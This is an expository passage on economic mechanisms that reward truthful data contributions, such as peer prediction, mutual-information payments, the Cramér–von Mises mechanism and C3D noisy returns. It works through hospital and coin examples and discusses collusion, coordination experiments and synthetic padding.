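| 25 records | All 25 | 1.60 |
| 25 records | 20, without the five lowest | About 0.5 |
| Two records | Both | 0.55 |
| Two records | Each of them ten times | −2.6 |
| Two records | 20 drawn from a bell curve around their average | −3.1 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| Nothing | 20 drawn from a bell curve around zero | −8.5 |

A hospital that submits 20 records implies that it knows the mean fairly precisely. If the records are based on only two patients, its estimate is usually further off than an estimate from 20 real records would be, and the error shows up in a comparison with the 480 other records. The hospital does much better by submitting its two real records.

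Filtering loses the hospital about 1.1 points. The proof covers only contributors that care only about the payment, so whether that loss would deter a drug company with an interest in the result depends on how much the operator pays per point.

### What the score can't distinguish

Some false submissions earn as much as truthful ones. In the hospital example, the beliefs that follow from a file depend only on the number of records and their average. A hospital can therefore replace its 20 real records with 20 invented ones that have the same average without reducing its reward. The swap is harmless to members who want only the average, but it would mislead anyone who used the records to study side effects.

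Chen, Shen and Zheng call a payment sensitive if every submission that leads to the wrong beliefs about $\theta$ earns strictly less than one that leads to the right ones. Their score is sensitive when the other contributors' data contain enough information about $\theta$. If $\theta$ has finitely many possible values and each produces a different distribution of records, the other contributors together need only one record fewer than the number of values, such as four flips for a coin with five possible biases.

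They also find the score sensitive for coins whose bias can take any value, except when the peer has only one flip. In that case, a contributor who saw three heads in four flips expects the peer's flip to be heads with probability 2/3, as would someone who saw one head in one flip or five in seven. All three reports therefore earn the same score, and the contributor can add three invented flips without changing it. A second flip from the peer removes the tie.

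### Three conditions, and a payment for nothing

Chen, Shen and Zheng rely on three assumptions:

- **Independence given the parameter.** Once $\theta$ is known, one contributor's data reveal nothing more about another's. Two hospitals that treated some of the same patients would violate this.
- **An agreed prior and model.** The operator must be able to work out what any dataset implies about $\theta$, and contributors must accept its calculation. They don't have to do the calculation themselves.
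- **One identity each.** Otherwise one person could open two accounts and submit matching inventions.

Contributors in a real exchange may break any of these, and even when all three hold, honesty is only one equilibrium among several.

Scores can be negative, so Chen, Shen and Zheng rescale them to keep every payment between zero and an equal share of the budget. Rescaling requires a known minimum and maximum, but scores in the hospital example have no minimum, because a hospital can report an average as far from the others' as it likes. With four coin flips each, the scores run from −3.23, when one side has four heads and the other four tails, to 1.02, when both have four heads or both have four tails. After rescaling, an honest contributor receives 83% of its maximum share on average. One that submits nothing receives 76%, and one that invents two heads and two tails receives 74%.

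An honest contributor with no data therefore still has no reason to lie, but most of the budget goes on payments that contributors could get without any data. The paper acknowledges this and warns that an outsider could use many fake accounts to collect such payments. An operator that also has to persuade contributors to gather data needs a steeper reward.

When the same contributors submit new data every day about a quantity that changes daily, the operator can avoid searching for a minimum and maximum by paying a day late. It rewards a contributor when its data agree with the others' data from the same day, and deducts when they agree with the others' data from the following day. Generic, plausible-looking records would agree equally well with both. Chen, Shen and Zheng give a version of this score that stays within fixed limits for any distribution.

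A truthful score may also divide the money unfairly. With only two contributors, the formula treats both datasets alike, so a contributor with four flips earns the same as a partner with 4,000. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and bases its rewards on genuine data that the operator keeps secret.

For images and text, the integral in the formula is usually too hard to compute. Chen, Qi and colleagues replace it with a ratio that gives the same answer at any single value $\eta$ of the parameter:

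$$PMI(D_1, D_2) = \frac{p(\eta \mid D_1)\; p(\eta \mid D_2)}{p(\eta)\; p(\eta \mid D_1, D_2)}.$$

For two contributors with three heads in four, at $\eta = 0.5$, this is $1.25 \times 1.25 / 0.984$, or 1.59 again. The operator needs to train only three models, one on each dataset and one on both together. The researchers tested this on pairs of small image datasets constructed to have known mutual information. Their estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.63 to 0.77 for the best earlier method. But an accurate ranking does not guarantee that honesty is optimal, because the proof requires the models' probabilities to be correct.

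### The Cramér–von Mises mechanism

Clinton and colleagues avoid unbounded scores by asking for a forecast of something that always lies between 0 and 1. For records that are single numbers, the operator handles each contributor as follows:

1. It pools the records that everybody else submitted.
2. It draws one record from the pool at random. Call this the evaluation point, $T$, and the remaining records $Z$.
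3. It computes the share of records in $Z$ that are no larger than $T$.
4. It computes the best guess of that share for someone who knew only $T$ and the contributor's data, on the assumption that the submission is genuine.
5. The contributor's loss is the squared difference between the guess and the actual share.

Suppose the evaluation point is a patient who improved by 12 points, and 70% of the other hospitals' patients improved by no more than that. If a hospital guesses 66% from its own records, its loss is $0.04^2 = 0.0016$.

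In the coin example, tails count as 0 and heads as 1. If the evaluation point is heads, no record is larger, so the guess is right and the loss is zero. If it is tails, the operator must guess the share of tails. For an honest contributor with three heads in four flips, the guess is 3/7, because the uniform prior adds one head and one tail, and the evaluation point adds another tail. If the contributor falsely reports one head in four, the guess is 5/7. Against a peer with four flips, the average loss is 0.034 for the honest report and 0.061 for the false one. Sending every flip twice gives an average loss of 0.035.

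The proof of truthfulness uses the standard fact that, among all guesses that depend only on a contributor's true data and the evaluation point, the conditional expectation has the smallest average squared error. The operator computes this expectation when the contributor is honest. Because any lie is determined by the true data, the operator's guess after a lie still depends only on that data and the evaluation point, so its average squared error can't be smaller. Another genuine record improves the guess, as long as the prior leaves some uncertainty to reduce.

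Because the loss is never above 1, an operator can pay each contributor its share of the budget times one minus the loss. No payment is negative, the total stays within the budget, and the scheme works for any distribution. But the penalties are small. In the hospital example, the average loss is about 0.005 for an honest hospital with 20 records and about 0.07 for one that adds 10 to every record. If the operator sets aside $10,000 for each hospital, the alteration costs the hospital roughly $670.

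The operator can make the penalty steeper, and can impose it by withholding data instead of charging money. In one version, each contributor receives a random part of the pool, and the larger the contributor's loss, the smaller that part is. Clinton and colleagues set the penalty so that an honest contributor ends up, on average, halfway between the value of its own data and that of everyone else's. For a hospital, that is halfway between a squared error of 5, from 20 records, and 0.21, from 480. This is the error that 38 records would give, so honest members lose most of the benefit of sharing. A milder penalty would keep honesty optimal and waste less, but liars would also lose less.

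To handle text and images, the operator chooses feature maps, functions that turn each record into a number. It runs the five steps for each feature and averages the losses. Honesty is optimal for any choice of features, but a lie that leaves every feature's values unchanged is not penalized. Clinton and colleagues concede that no way of choosing features is best in every case.

### Why a good test can be a bad reward

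Statisticians already have many two-sample tests, which measure whether two sets of records could come from the same source. An operator might simply use one of these measures as the loss. Clinton and colleagues tried this with three of them in simulations:

- The mean difference is the gap between the two averages.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares, at every value, the share of each dataset at or below it, and takes the largest gap.
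- The original Cramér–von Mises (CvM) statistic adds up the squares of these gaps over all the records.

The first simulation used coins, with a prior that made nearly fair coins more likely. A contributor padded its real flips with invented ones, either from a fair coin or from a coin with the same share of heads as its own data. Each of the three statistics gave at least one of these tricks a lower loss than honesty, while the new mechanism gave both a higher loss.

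Padding can help because of the prior. Under the simulation's prior, someone who sees four heads in four flips should estimate the coin's chance of heads at 75%, since such a run is more often luck than the result of a coin that always lands heads. If the contributor adds two invented heads and two invented tails, its file shows 75% heads. Against a large honest pool, the average gap between the file's mean and the pool's mean falls from 0.25 to 0.12. Under the new mechanism, the operator has already applied the prior to the submission, so a contributor that pads its data applies the prior a second time and makes the estimate worse.

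In the second simulation, the data followed a bell curve and the contributor inserted fake values between its real ones. This lowered the KS loss because it smoothed the steps in the contributor's cumulative distribution. The other two statistics and the new mechanism all gave the padded data a higher loss. The mean difference is a sound basis for rewards when contributors estimate the mean of a bell curve without a prior, which is how Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy used it, but the coin example shows that it can fail on other data.

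A fraud test and a reward also need to treat dataset size differently. A test should produce similar values for honest submissions of every size, so that one threshold suits them all. The CvM statistic does this by multiplying the squared gaps by a factor that grows with the amount of data, so honest submissions average about 1/6 at any size. As a reward, it would therefore give contributors no reason to supply more genuine records. A threshold also gives them no reason to be more honest than passing requires, as with the check that misses two fakes.

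A truthful reward can be a poor test for fraud because it favours honesty only on average. If a contributor and its peer both have three heads in four, the honest contributor's loss is 0 when the evaluation point is heads and 0.18 when it is tails, so a single high loss does not prove fraud.

### Doing without a prior

Few operators could write down a prior for photographs or sentences, and even if they could, finding the best guess may take too much computation. Clinton and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version, which replaces the best guess with the share of the contributor's own records that are no larger than the evaluation point. The operator can first supplement these records with some of the other contributors' records, $W$, which it then leaves out of $Z$.

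Honesty is now only approximately optimal. For continuous data, the average loss of an honest contributor with dataset $X$ is

$$\frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{1}{|X|+|W|} + \frac{1}{|Z|}\right),$$

where the bars stand for the number of records. No lie can bring it below $1/(6|Z|)$, so a liar can gain at most $1/(6(|X|+|W|))$. That amount shrinks as data accumulate, but so does the honest loss. With 500 records and no supplement, the possible gain is 0.00033, which is nearly the whole of the honest loss when the pool is large.

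A hospital can achieve a good part of this gain. The next table shows average losses in the hospital example without a supplement and with a supplement of 230 records from the other hospitals.

| What the hospital holds and submits | No supplement | 230 records added |
|---|---|---|
| Holds two records, submits both | 0.084 | 0.00139 |
| Holds two, submits 20 drawn from a bell curve around their average | 0.046 | 0.00157 |
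| Holds 20 records, submits all | 0.0087 | 0.00134 |
| Holds 20, submits 20 values spaced evenly along a bell curve around their average | 0.0051 | 0.00131 |

Without the supplement, both fakes benefit the hospital, because it knows that results follow a bell curve, and a submission shaped like one is closer to the large pool than a handful of real records is. With the supplement, the fake based on two records no longer benefits the hospital, and the evenly spaced one reduces its loss by less than 2%. But the supplement also weakens the reward for genuine data, since a hospital with 20 real records now has a loss only about 4% lower than one with two.

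### Tests with text and images

Clinton and colleagues tested the prior-free version on real data, without a supplement. For text, they used SQuAD, a collection of crowdworkers' questions about Wikipedia passages, and divided it among 100 contributors with 500 questions each, or 20 with 2,500 each. One contributor doubled its dataset by showing a language model five of its questions at a time and asking for five more in the same style. For images, a contributor with 100 or 1,000 photographs of flowers used an image generator to make a variation of each one. The operator used small neural networks to extract 768 features from each question and 384 from each image.

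| Measure used as the loss | 500 questions: honest, padded | 2,500 questions: honest, padded | 1,000 images: honest, padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mechanism, prior-free | 0.0003, 0.0011 | 0.00003, 0.0005 | 0.0002, 0.0032 |
| KS | 0.038, 0.052 | 0.013, 0.031 | 0.029, 0.074 |
| CvM | 0.15, 0.86 | 0.16, 3.28 | 0.15, 4.55 |
| Mean difference | 0.0043, 0.0095 | 0.0015, 0.0069 | 0.016, 0.090 |

Padding raised the loss under all four measures, which also agreed for 100 images. These experiments show that the new mechanism works against this kind of padding, but not that it works better than an ordinary test. The case for the mechanism rests on the proofs and the simulations with coins.

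The fakes were also fairly weak. They came from Llama 3.2-1B and Segmind Stable Diffusion-1B, which are very small models by current standards, and the contributor didn't adapt them to the mechanism. For instance, it could have generated many more records than it needed and kept those whose features best matched its genuine data. Nobody seems to have published a test with stronger generators. There is little reassurance from theory for the prior-free version, because its guarantee at 500 records doesn't rule out a lie that removes almost all of the loss.

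In principle, the versions with a prior are safe against any generator trained only on the contributor's own data. But a large language model is trained on a great deal of other text, and Chen, Qi and colleagues note that synthetic data from an outside source can contain new information. Suppose a contributor has three heads in four flips but also knows that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. If it invents thousands of flips at that rate, its average score under the mutual-information payment rises from 0.15 to 0.23. The operator is then paying for real knowledge that was missing from its prior, though the other members gain little from it if they can all use the same model.

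## Getting contributors to collect data as well as report it

So far we have assumed that each hospital already has its records when it decides what to submit. In practice, a hospital first decides how many records to collect, knowing what it could later pass off as data.

The operator needs one reward rule that gets contributors both to collect data and to report it honestly. A reward that only makes honesty optimal can leave contributors idle. Under the rescaled mutual-information payment, for example, a contributor with no data earned almost as much as one with four coin flips. A reward for quantity brings in 20 records from every hospital, but the hospitals may have invented them. The rule must make honesty optimal for any number of records a hospital might hold, and each genuine record must raise the reward by enough to cover the cost of collecting it.

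### Paying for accuracy

Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2015), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, reward contributors for collecting data with payments that depend on a cross-check against the others' data. A simple version for the hospitals works as follows. The operator gives each hospital a fixed sum and deducts $d$ times the squared gap between that hospital's average and the average of the others' records. If the hospital submits $n$ genuine records and the others submit $M$, the expected deduction is

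$$d\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{M}\right).$$

When the true mean could be anything, no estimate has a smaller worst-case error than the plain average. A hospital therefore can't reduce its worst-case deduction by processing its records before it submits them. If it has two records and repeats them ten times, or draws 20 from a model fitted to them, its worst-case deduction is no smaller than if it had sent only the two.

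That gives the hospital a reason to report honestly for any given $n$. The hospital chooses $n$ to minimise $d\sigma^2/n + cn$, so it collects $\sigma\sqrt{d/c}$ records. If the operator wants 20 records, it sets $d = cn^2/\sigma^2 = 0.04$. The deduction then averages about 0.2 for a hospital with 20 records and 2.0 for one with two, which has saved only 0.18 on collection. A hospital that invents numbers averaging 10 too high loses about 4.0.

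At the best $n$, the part of the deduction that comes from the hospital's own sampling error equals its collection cost, and here both are 0.2. The deduction is harmless if it is in money, because the operator can refund the expected amount by adding it to the fixed sum. An exchange without money has to penalise members by giving them worse data, and it cannot refund that loss.

### Returning noisy data

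Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy use worse data as the penalty. They call their mechanism C3D, for "Cross-Check and Corrupt based on Difference". With 25 hospitals, the operator does the following for each one:

1. It pools the 480 records that the other hospitals submitted.
2. It draws 20 of them at random. Call these $Z$.
3. It squares the gap between the average of the hospital's submission and the average of $Z$, and multiplies the result by $\alpha^2$. Call this $\eta^2$.
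4. It adds a separate random error, with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$, to each of the other 460 records. Call the noisy records $Z'$.
5. It gives the hospital $Z$, $Z'$ and the value of $\eta^2$.

The operator compares the submission with $Z$ because nobody knows the true mean, which would be the ideal benchmark. Twenty records are enough for this comparison because an honest submission has the same sampling error as $Z$.

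The multiplier $\alpha$ determines how much data a hospital collects. If a hospital collects $n$ records and submits them honestly, its expected squared error is

$$R(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{460}{\sigma^2+\eta^2} + \frac{n+20}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}\right], \qquad \eta^2 = \alpha^2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{20}\right)x^2,$$

where $x$ follows a standard bell curve. One more genuine record adds a little to the hospital's own data, but its main effect is to bring the hospital's average closer to that of $Z$, which makes all 460 noisy records slightly cleaner. Chen and colleagues choose $\alpha$ so that, at 20 records, this benefit is exactly 0.01, the cost of a record. Under plain pooling, the same record was worth 0.0004 to the hospital that collected it.

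The equation for $\alpha$ has no simple solution, but $\alpha$ is always larger than the square root of the recommended number of records. For the 25 hospitals, that square root is 4.47 and $\alpha$ is about 5.32.

An honest hospital's average and the average of $Z$ each have a variance of 5, so the squared gap between them averages 10 and the noise variance averages about 283, or 2.8 times the natural variance of the records. If a hospital invents 20 numbers that average one standard deviation too high, the squared gap averages 105 and the noise variance is almost 3,000, or 30 times the natural variance.

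The table compares the hospital's losses with those under the 20-record minimum. The other 24 hospitals are honest, and the hospital makes the best use of whatever it has.

| What the hospital does | Loss with a 20-record minimum | Loss with noisy returns |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: collects 20 records, submits them | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Filtering: collects 25, hides the five lowest | 0.45 | About 1.0 |
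| Altering: collects 20, adds 10 to each | 0.40 | 1.91 |
| Duplication: collects two, submits each ten times | 0.23 | 1.50 |
| Fitted model: collects two, submits 20 drawn from a bell curve around their average | 0.23 | 1.55 |
| Invention: submits 20 made-up records that average 10 too high | 0.21 | 2.7 |

Every lie that used to reduce a contributor's loss now leaves it with at least twice the loss it would have if it were honest. A contributor that invents data would have done better working alone, where its loss would be 2. In the worst case, where its numbers are nowhere near the truth, the noisy records are worthless and its loss is 5. Filtering now adds about 0.25 to a hospital's loss instead of 0.05. That still might not stop a company that wants to make its own drug look good.

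This protection also adds noise to what honest hospitals receive, because their averages differ from that of $Z$ by chance. Their squared error averages 0.54 instead of 0.20, as if the pool held 186 records instead of 500. The total loss is about 18.5, well below the 26 of plain pooling and the 50 of working alone, but above the minimum of 10.

### Making the best of noisy records

A hospital that receives noisy data shouldn't treat all its records alike. The recommended estimate weights each record by the inverse of its variance:

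$$\hat\mu = \frac{\dfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\displaystyle\sum_{u \in X \cup Z} u \;+\; \dfrac{1}{\sigma^2+\eta^2}\displaystyle\sum_{u \in Z'} u}{\dfrac{|X|+|Z|}{\sigma^2} + \dfrac{|Z'|}{\sigma^2+\eta^2}}.$$

With a noise variance of 283, a noisy record has about a quarter of the weight of a clean one, so the 460 noisy records count as much as 120 clean ones. The hospital can compute the weights because the operator tells it $\eta^2$.

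The operator has to assume that every hospital uses the best possible estimate, even if some don't. Suppose it instead expects hospitals to take a simple average of all 500 records. Noise hurts a simple average more than a weighted one, so a smaller multiplier of about 4.2 would make 20 records optimal. But a hospital that used the weighted average would then do best to collect only 16 or 17 records, and the other members would receive less data.

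The operator can waste much less if members have to accept its estimate, as in some federated-learning systems where the server installs a finished model on each member's device. Chen and colleagues show that the total loss can then come as close to the minimum as the operator likes.

The penalty formula suggests how this is possible. If the noise variance is proportional to the squared gap, an honest hospital loses about as much from noise as it spends on collection, which here makes its loss $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$. If the operator uses the $k$th power of the squared gap instead, the penalty rises more steeply around the honest level, so a smaller average penalty has the same effect on effort and the extra loss falls to about $0.2/k$. Chen and colleagues place the method of Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou in this family, where it corresponds to $k = 1$ and has a total loss of 1.5 times the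 minimum. None of these rules works if members can see the noisy data and compute their own estimates.

### Why honesty is an equilibrium

The proof is difficult mainly because a hospital chooses its submission and its estimate together, so it might submit odd data to learn from the operator's response. The noise also depends on the data, so the records a hospital holds at the end are neither independent nor identically distributed.

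Chen and colleagues first fix the number of records collected, and suppose that the true mean itself comes from a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\ell$. Because the hospital knows its own submission, $Z$ and $\eta^2$, the noise level has nothing more to tell it. Its uncertainty about the mean then has a simple form. The variance is

$$\left(\frac{|Z'|}{\sigma^2+\eta^2} + \frac{|X|+|Z|}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{\ell^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

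The submission affects this only through $\eta^2$, so the hospital wants its submitted average to be as close as possible to that of $Z$. The best way to achieve this is to shrink every record slightly towards zero, by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2/(|X|\ell^2)}.$$

With 20 records, the factor is 20/21 when $\ell = 10$ and 0.9995 when $\ell = 100$. As $\ell$ grows, the best submission approaches the true dataset and the best estimate approaches the weighted average above.

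A strategy's average error under any such bell curve can't exceed its worst-case error, so the smallest achievable average error is a lower limit on every strategy's worst-case error. As $\ell$ grows, this limit rises to the worst-case error of the honest strategy, so no other strategy can do better in the worst case. Exact honesty depends on judging strategies by their worst case, since a hospital that really did expect the mean to be near zero would gain a little by shading its figures.

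The second step assumes that the hospital reports honestly and chooses only $n$. The hospital's loss, $R(n) + cn$, is convex in $n$, meaning it falls to a single minimum and then rises. The choice of $\alpha$ puts that minimum at $n = 20$. Individual rationality follows because a hospital can always collect 100 records and ignore what the operator sends.

Finally, Chen and colleagues compute the ratio of the total loss to the minimum. Writing $a$ for $\alpha^2$ divided by the recommended number of records, the ratio is

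$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{10a-1}{4a(m+1)/m-1}+1\right).$$

Because $a$ is greater than 1, the ratio is always below 2. For the 25 hospitals, $a$ is about 1.42 and the ratio is 1.85. As membership grows, $a$ approaches 1 and the ratio approaches 2, so the total loss in a large exchange is about double the minimum. But each member's loss still falls as more members join, whereas under plain pooling it never drops below 1.

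With four or fewer members, the mechanism adds no noise and is the same as plain pooling, which wastes little in a group that small. By the same formula, plain pooling remains slightly better up to nine members, and adding noise is worthwhile only from about ten.

The exact result holds for normally distributed data with a known variance. For records with many dimensions and other distributions, Chen and colleagues show that honesty is nearly optimal, and the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. They expect only approximate guarantees to be possible for most learning problems, because nobody knows the best estimator exactly. The Cramér–von Mises mechanism covers more types of data but needs a prior for its exact guarantee.

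### When some members collect more cheaply than others

Equal costs make the hospital example easy, because everyone does the same share of the work and there is plenty of data to check each submission against. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of equal costs. In its setting, members want to know several quantities, and each member has its own cost for sampling each quantity. Some members may be unable to sample some quantities at all.

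Their example has one quantity, a standard deviation of 10, and three members who pay 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1 per record. The table shows several ways of dividing the work if everyone is honest.

| Division of the work | Records collected | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Each member works alone | 55, 39, 32 | 3.6, 5.1, 6.3 |
| Smallest total loss | 95, 0, 0 | 4.2, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Smallest total loss that leaves nobody worse off than alone | 71, 7, 0 | 3.6, 1.7, 1.3 |
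| Equal losses | 41, 21, 14 | 2.7, 2.7, 2.7 |

Total loss is smallest when the member with the lowest collection cost collects all the records, but that member would rather leave. The third division keeps it in the exchange but gives it no benefit from sharing. The operator also can't enforce this division. The second member could collect none of its seven records, use the first member's 71 and cut its loss to 1.4. If the first member invents its 71 records, the operator has only seven others to compare them with.

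Clinton and colleagues therefore adjust the division before they apply noise. If a member's loss from working alone is at most four times its loss under the plan, the operator tells it to collect for itself and returns only the average of its own data. The operator also raises very small shares among the remaining members. It then checks each remaining member's submission against the others' data, as in C3D, and returns an estimate in which the others' data carry noise.

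The result has a truthful equilibrium, and no member does worse than they would alone. If the planned division leaves every member at least as well off on each quantity separately as they would be working alone, the total loss is at most eight times that of the best arrangement members would accept. Otherwise, it is at most $\sqrt{m}$ times the loss of that arrangement.

A factor of eight is a weak guarantee. When costs are equal, members who work alone have a total loss of $\sqrt m$ times the minimum, so the guarantee is better than working alone only when there are more than 64 members. In the three-member example, the adjustment returns the two members with the lowest costs to working alone. Clinton and colleagues also let the operator start from a fairer division, such as the one with equal losses. If that division meets the same condition, each member's loss is at most eight times what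 it would be under that division.

They prove that the factor of $\sqrt m$ is sometimes unavoidable, whatever the mechanism. Suppose only one of the 25 hospitals treats a certain disease, and it depends on the others for data about another disease. The group would do best if this hospital collected 500 records at 0.01 each. But nobody else has data on the disease it treats, so it can submit invented records without changing what it gets back, and keep the genuine ones for its own use. It therefore collects only the 100 records it wants for itself. The other hospitals' squared error for the disease it treats is then at least 1, instead of 0.2. No amount of noise can help, because the operator has nothing to compare the submission with.

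### A market in which two contributors do all the work

When buyers want the data and contributors want only money, the operator can go back to paying contributors. In Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy's marketplace, the broker aims to maximise welfare, the value of the data to the buyers minus the cost of collecting it. An earlier version of the paper, *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025), focuses on the broker's profit and on prices under which no buyer would prefer another buyer's purchase.

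The broker needs at least two contributors, because a sole contributor could invent all its data. If contributors were honest, the cheapest one would collect everything. For estimating a single mean, one record from the second-cheapest contributor is enough, so if the buyers need $N$ records, the cheapest contributor collects the other $N-1$.

As above, the payment is a fixed part minus $d$ times the squared gap between the two averages, with $d = cn^2/\sigma^2$ for a contributor that should collect $n$ records at cost $c$. The fixed part covers collection costs, refunds the expected deduction and adds a share of the surplus. A contributor that submits the wrong number of records loses the fixed part. The broker adjusts the buyers' prices by the same amounts, so buyers pay less when the two datasets disagree, and the money collected always equals the money paid out.

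The only welfare loss comes from buying one record at the second-lowest cost instead of the lowest, a difference of $c_2 - c_1$. If the two lowest costs are 0.01 and 0.02 per record, the loss is 0.01. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy prove that no mechanism with a truthful equilibrium can do better, because any such equilibrium needs at least two contributors who collect data.

This figure leaves out risk. Suppose the broker wants 500 records with a standard deviation of 10. The first contributor spends 4.99 on 499 records, and its multiplier $d$ is about 25. The second contributor's single record is typically 10 away from the true mean, so the deduction averages about 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 3,500. The refund cancels the average but not the variation, so the first contributor's pay can swing by 700 times its collection cost, and it may owe the broker money.

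If the two contributors collect 250 records each, the standard deviation of the first contributor's pay falls to about 7, but the welfare loss rises from 0.01 to 2.5. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy recommend an even split when several contributors share the lowest cost, because it then causes no welfare loss. When only one does, their one-record check is optimal only if everyone cares solely about average payments. They also expect learning tasks with more unknown parameters to need more records from the second contributor.

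### Why honesty depends on the other contributors

Under all these mechanisms, honesty is a contributor's best strategy only if the other contributors are honest. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy proved that no mechanism can remove this condition in the marketplace, because a contributor whose rivals collect no data does better by inventing its own records too.

In symbols, let $P(\mu)$ be the contributor's expected payment for submitting $n$ records drawn from a bell curve around $\mu$. Records invented around any number $\mu'$ earn $P(\mu')$ and cost nothing, while honest collection guarantees only the worst-case payment minus the cost:

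$$P(\mu') \;\ge\; \inf_{\mu} P(\mu) \;>\; \inf_{\mu} P(\mu) - cn.$$

The same argument holds if the contributor would have altered its genuine records before submitting them, because it can alter invented records in the same way. So if the others collect nothing, the contributor's only best response is to collect nothing too. A dominant strategy has to be a best response to everything the others might do, so it can't involve collecting any data.

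Hospitals differ from these contributors because they use the data themselves. A hospital that gets nothing useful from the others does best by collecting 100 records, the amount it would collect alone. A dominant strategy would therefore have to mean collecting 100 records in every case, even when the other hospitals are honest and generous. Collection by itself would then cost 1, half the loss from working alone.

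Clinton and colleagues prove that this limit holds for any mechanism with a dominant strategy: each member's loss is at least half its stand-alone loss. For the 25 hospitals, the total loss would be at least 25, barely below the 26 under plain pooling and well above the 18.5 under C3D. The limit also applies to any mechanism that guarantees a member never does worse than it would alone, however the others behave.

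An exchange can therefore achieve most of the gains from sharing only if its members take a risk. Suppose a hospital collects 20 records in good faith, and the other 24 hospitals send nonsense. Even if it notices and discards everything it receives, its squared error is 5 and its loss is 5.2. If it had worked alone, its loss would have been 2.

Both mechanisms also have dishonest equilibria alongside the honest one. Under C3D, all the hospitals could add the same constant to their records and subtract it again from their final estimates. This would not harm them, but it would mislead any outsider who used the data. In the marketplace, the two contributors could both submit only zeros. Their averages would match, so neither would have a reason to change. In the 500-record example, the first contributor would save its collection costs and keep the whole refund of about 2,500 at the buyers'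 expense.

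## Competitors, collusion, copies and contributors who differ

If 24 hospitals are honest, peer comparison gives the 25th a reason to be honest too. But the comparison favours data that match what the others submit, whether or not those submissions are true, so hospitals that talk to one another can agree on what to submit.

### Agreeing on a lie

Suppose all 25 hospitals submit the same invented list of 20 plausible values that average 30. The table shows how each hospital fares under four of the rules from earlier sections.

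| Rule | Everyone honest | Everyone submits the invented list |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual-information score (higher is better) | 1.50 | 5.8 |
| Prior-free Cramér–von Mises loss | 0.0087 | Almost 0 |
| Deduction for disagreement, plus collection costs | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total loss when the operator returns noisy data | 0.74 | 2.0 |

The first three rules pay contributors, and all three favour the pact. The mutual-information score does so most strongly because it rewards surprising agreement. Under the agreed prior, an average of 30 is three standard deviations from the expected value, so a hospital that matches it looks very well informed. If the true effect is near zero, a hospital that breaks the pact by submitting its real records scores about −85.

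The last rule, the C3D mechanism of Chen and colleagues, rewards members with data. If the hospitals collude to submit matching invented numbers, the operator finds no disagreement and adds no noise, but the data each hospital receives are useless. Each hospital then has a loss of 2, the same as if it worked alone. Members who want the data therefore have a good reason to reject such a pact.

They have no such reason to reject a pact that misleads only outsiders, such as the shared constant that Chen and colleagues mention. The mutual-information score even rewards such a pact. If every hospital adds 30 to its genuine records, each scores about 5.8 and still learns the true effect, but a regulator who relies on the pooled figures will be wrong by 30 points.

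### Will people settle on honesty?

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, who introduced peer prediction, expected people to settle on the honest equilibrium because participants often can't communicate and many prefer to tell the truth. The truth is also an obvious choice for strangers who want their reports to match. Designers can also alter the payments so that other equilibria pay less than honesty, as Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck (2016) do in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*.

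In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested these expectations with 1,988 online workers in 861 games. In each round, the computer randomly picked one of two types of house. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise gave out gummy bears. Each player privately received one sweet from the house and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid players according to how their claims compared with other players' claims. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims.

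In the first version, a player earned $1.50 if they and a randomly chosen partner both claimed M&M's, $1.20 if both claimed gummy bears, and $0.10 or $0.30 if they disagreed. If everyone had been honest, players would have earned an average of $0.91 a round. By the end, all the players in about 46% of games were claiming M&M's whatever they received, while players in only 5% of games had settled on honesty.

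In another version, the four players earned $0.15 each if they all made the same claim, while honesty would have earned them $0.50 each. This stopped nearly all the uniform claims, but no game settled on honesty. When players instead received a flat $0.90 a round, two thirds told the truth in every round.

The experiment is strong evidence against assuming that honesty will prevail by default, but it differs from a data exchange in several ways. Lehmann points out that players had many rounds to learn to coordinate, and that telling the truth took no effort, which makes the flat payment look better than it would in a data exchange. Hospitals on a flat payment would have no reason to collect any data. Kong and colleagues object that nobody told the players about the honest equilibrium, whereas a real operator would.

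Assuring people that honesty will maximise their earnings does seem to help. Lehmann reviews several experiments that tried this. In one, Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognised, including some that didn't exist. When participants were paid for each item they claimed to know, they claimed many of the invented ones, but the assurance removed almost all of this bias. Lehmann also warns that such an assurance may be false, since honesty pays best only if the others are honest. A company with legal and statistical advisers would probably notice if the assurance were false.

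### Signals that everyone can see

Chen, Shen and Zheng's payment for daily data deducts for agreement across days. It belongs to a family of rules meant to pay nothing for agreement that doesn't depend on the data. Suppose two people each flip the same coin once a day, and the coin's bias changes every day. Honest reports match two thirds of the time on the same day and half the time across days, so honesty earns the difference, 1/6 on average. If both people always report heads, their reports match just as often across days as on the same day, so they earn nothing. For reports with two possible values, *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that uninformative reporting earns zero under a rule of this kind, and that no equilibrium pays more than honesty, as long as people base their reports only on what they privately observed.

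That last condition is easy to break. Suppose neither person flips a coin, and both report heads whenever the previous night's winning lottery number was odd and tails otherwise. They always match on the same day and match half the time across days, so they earn 1/2, three times as much as honest reporters.

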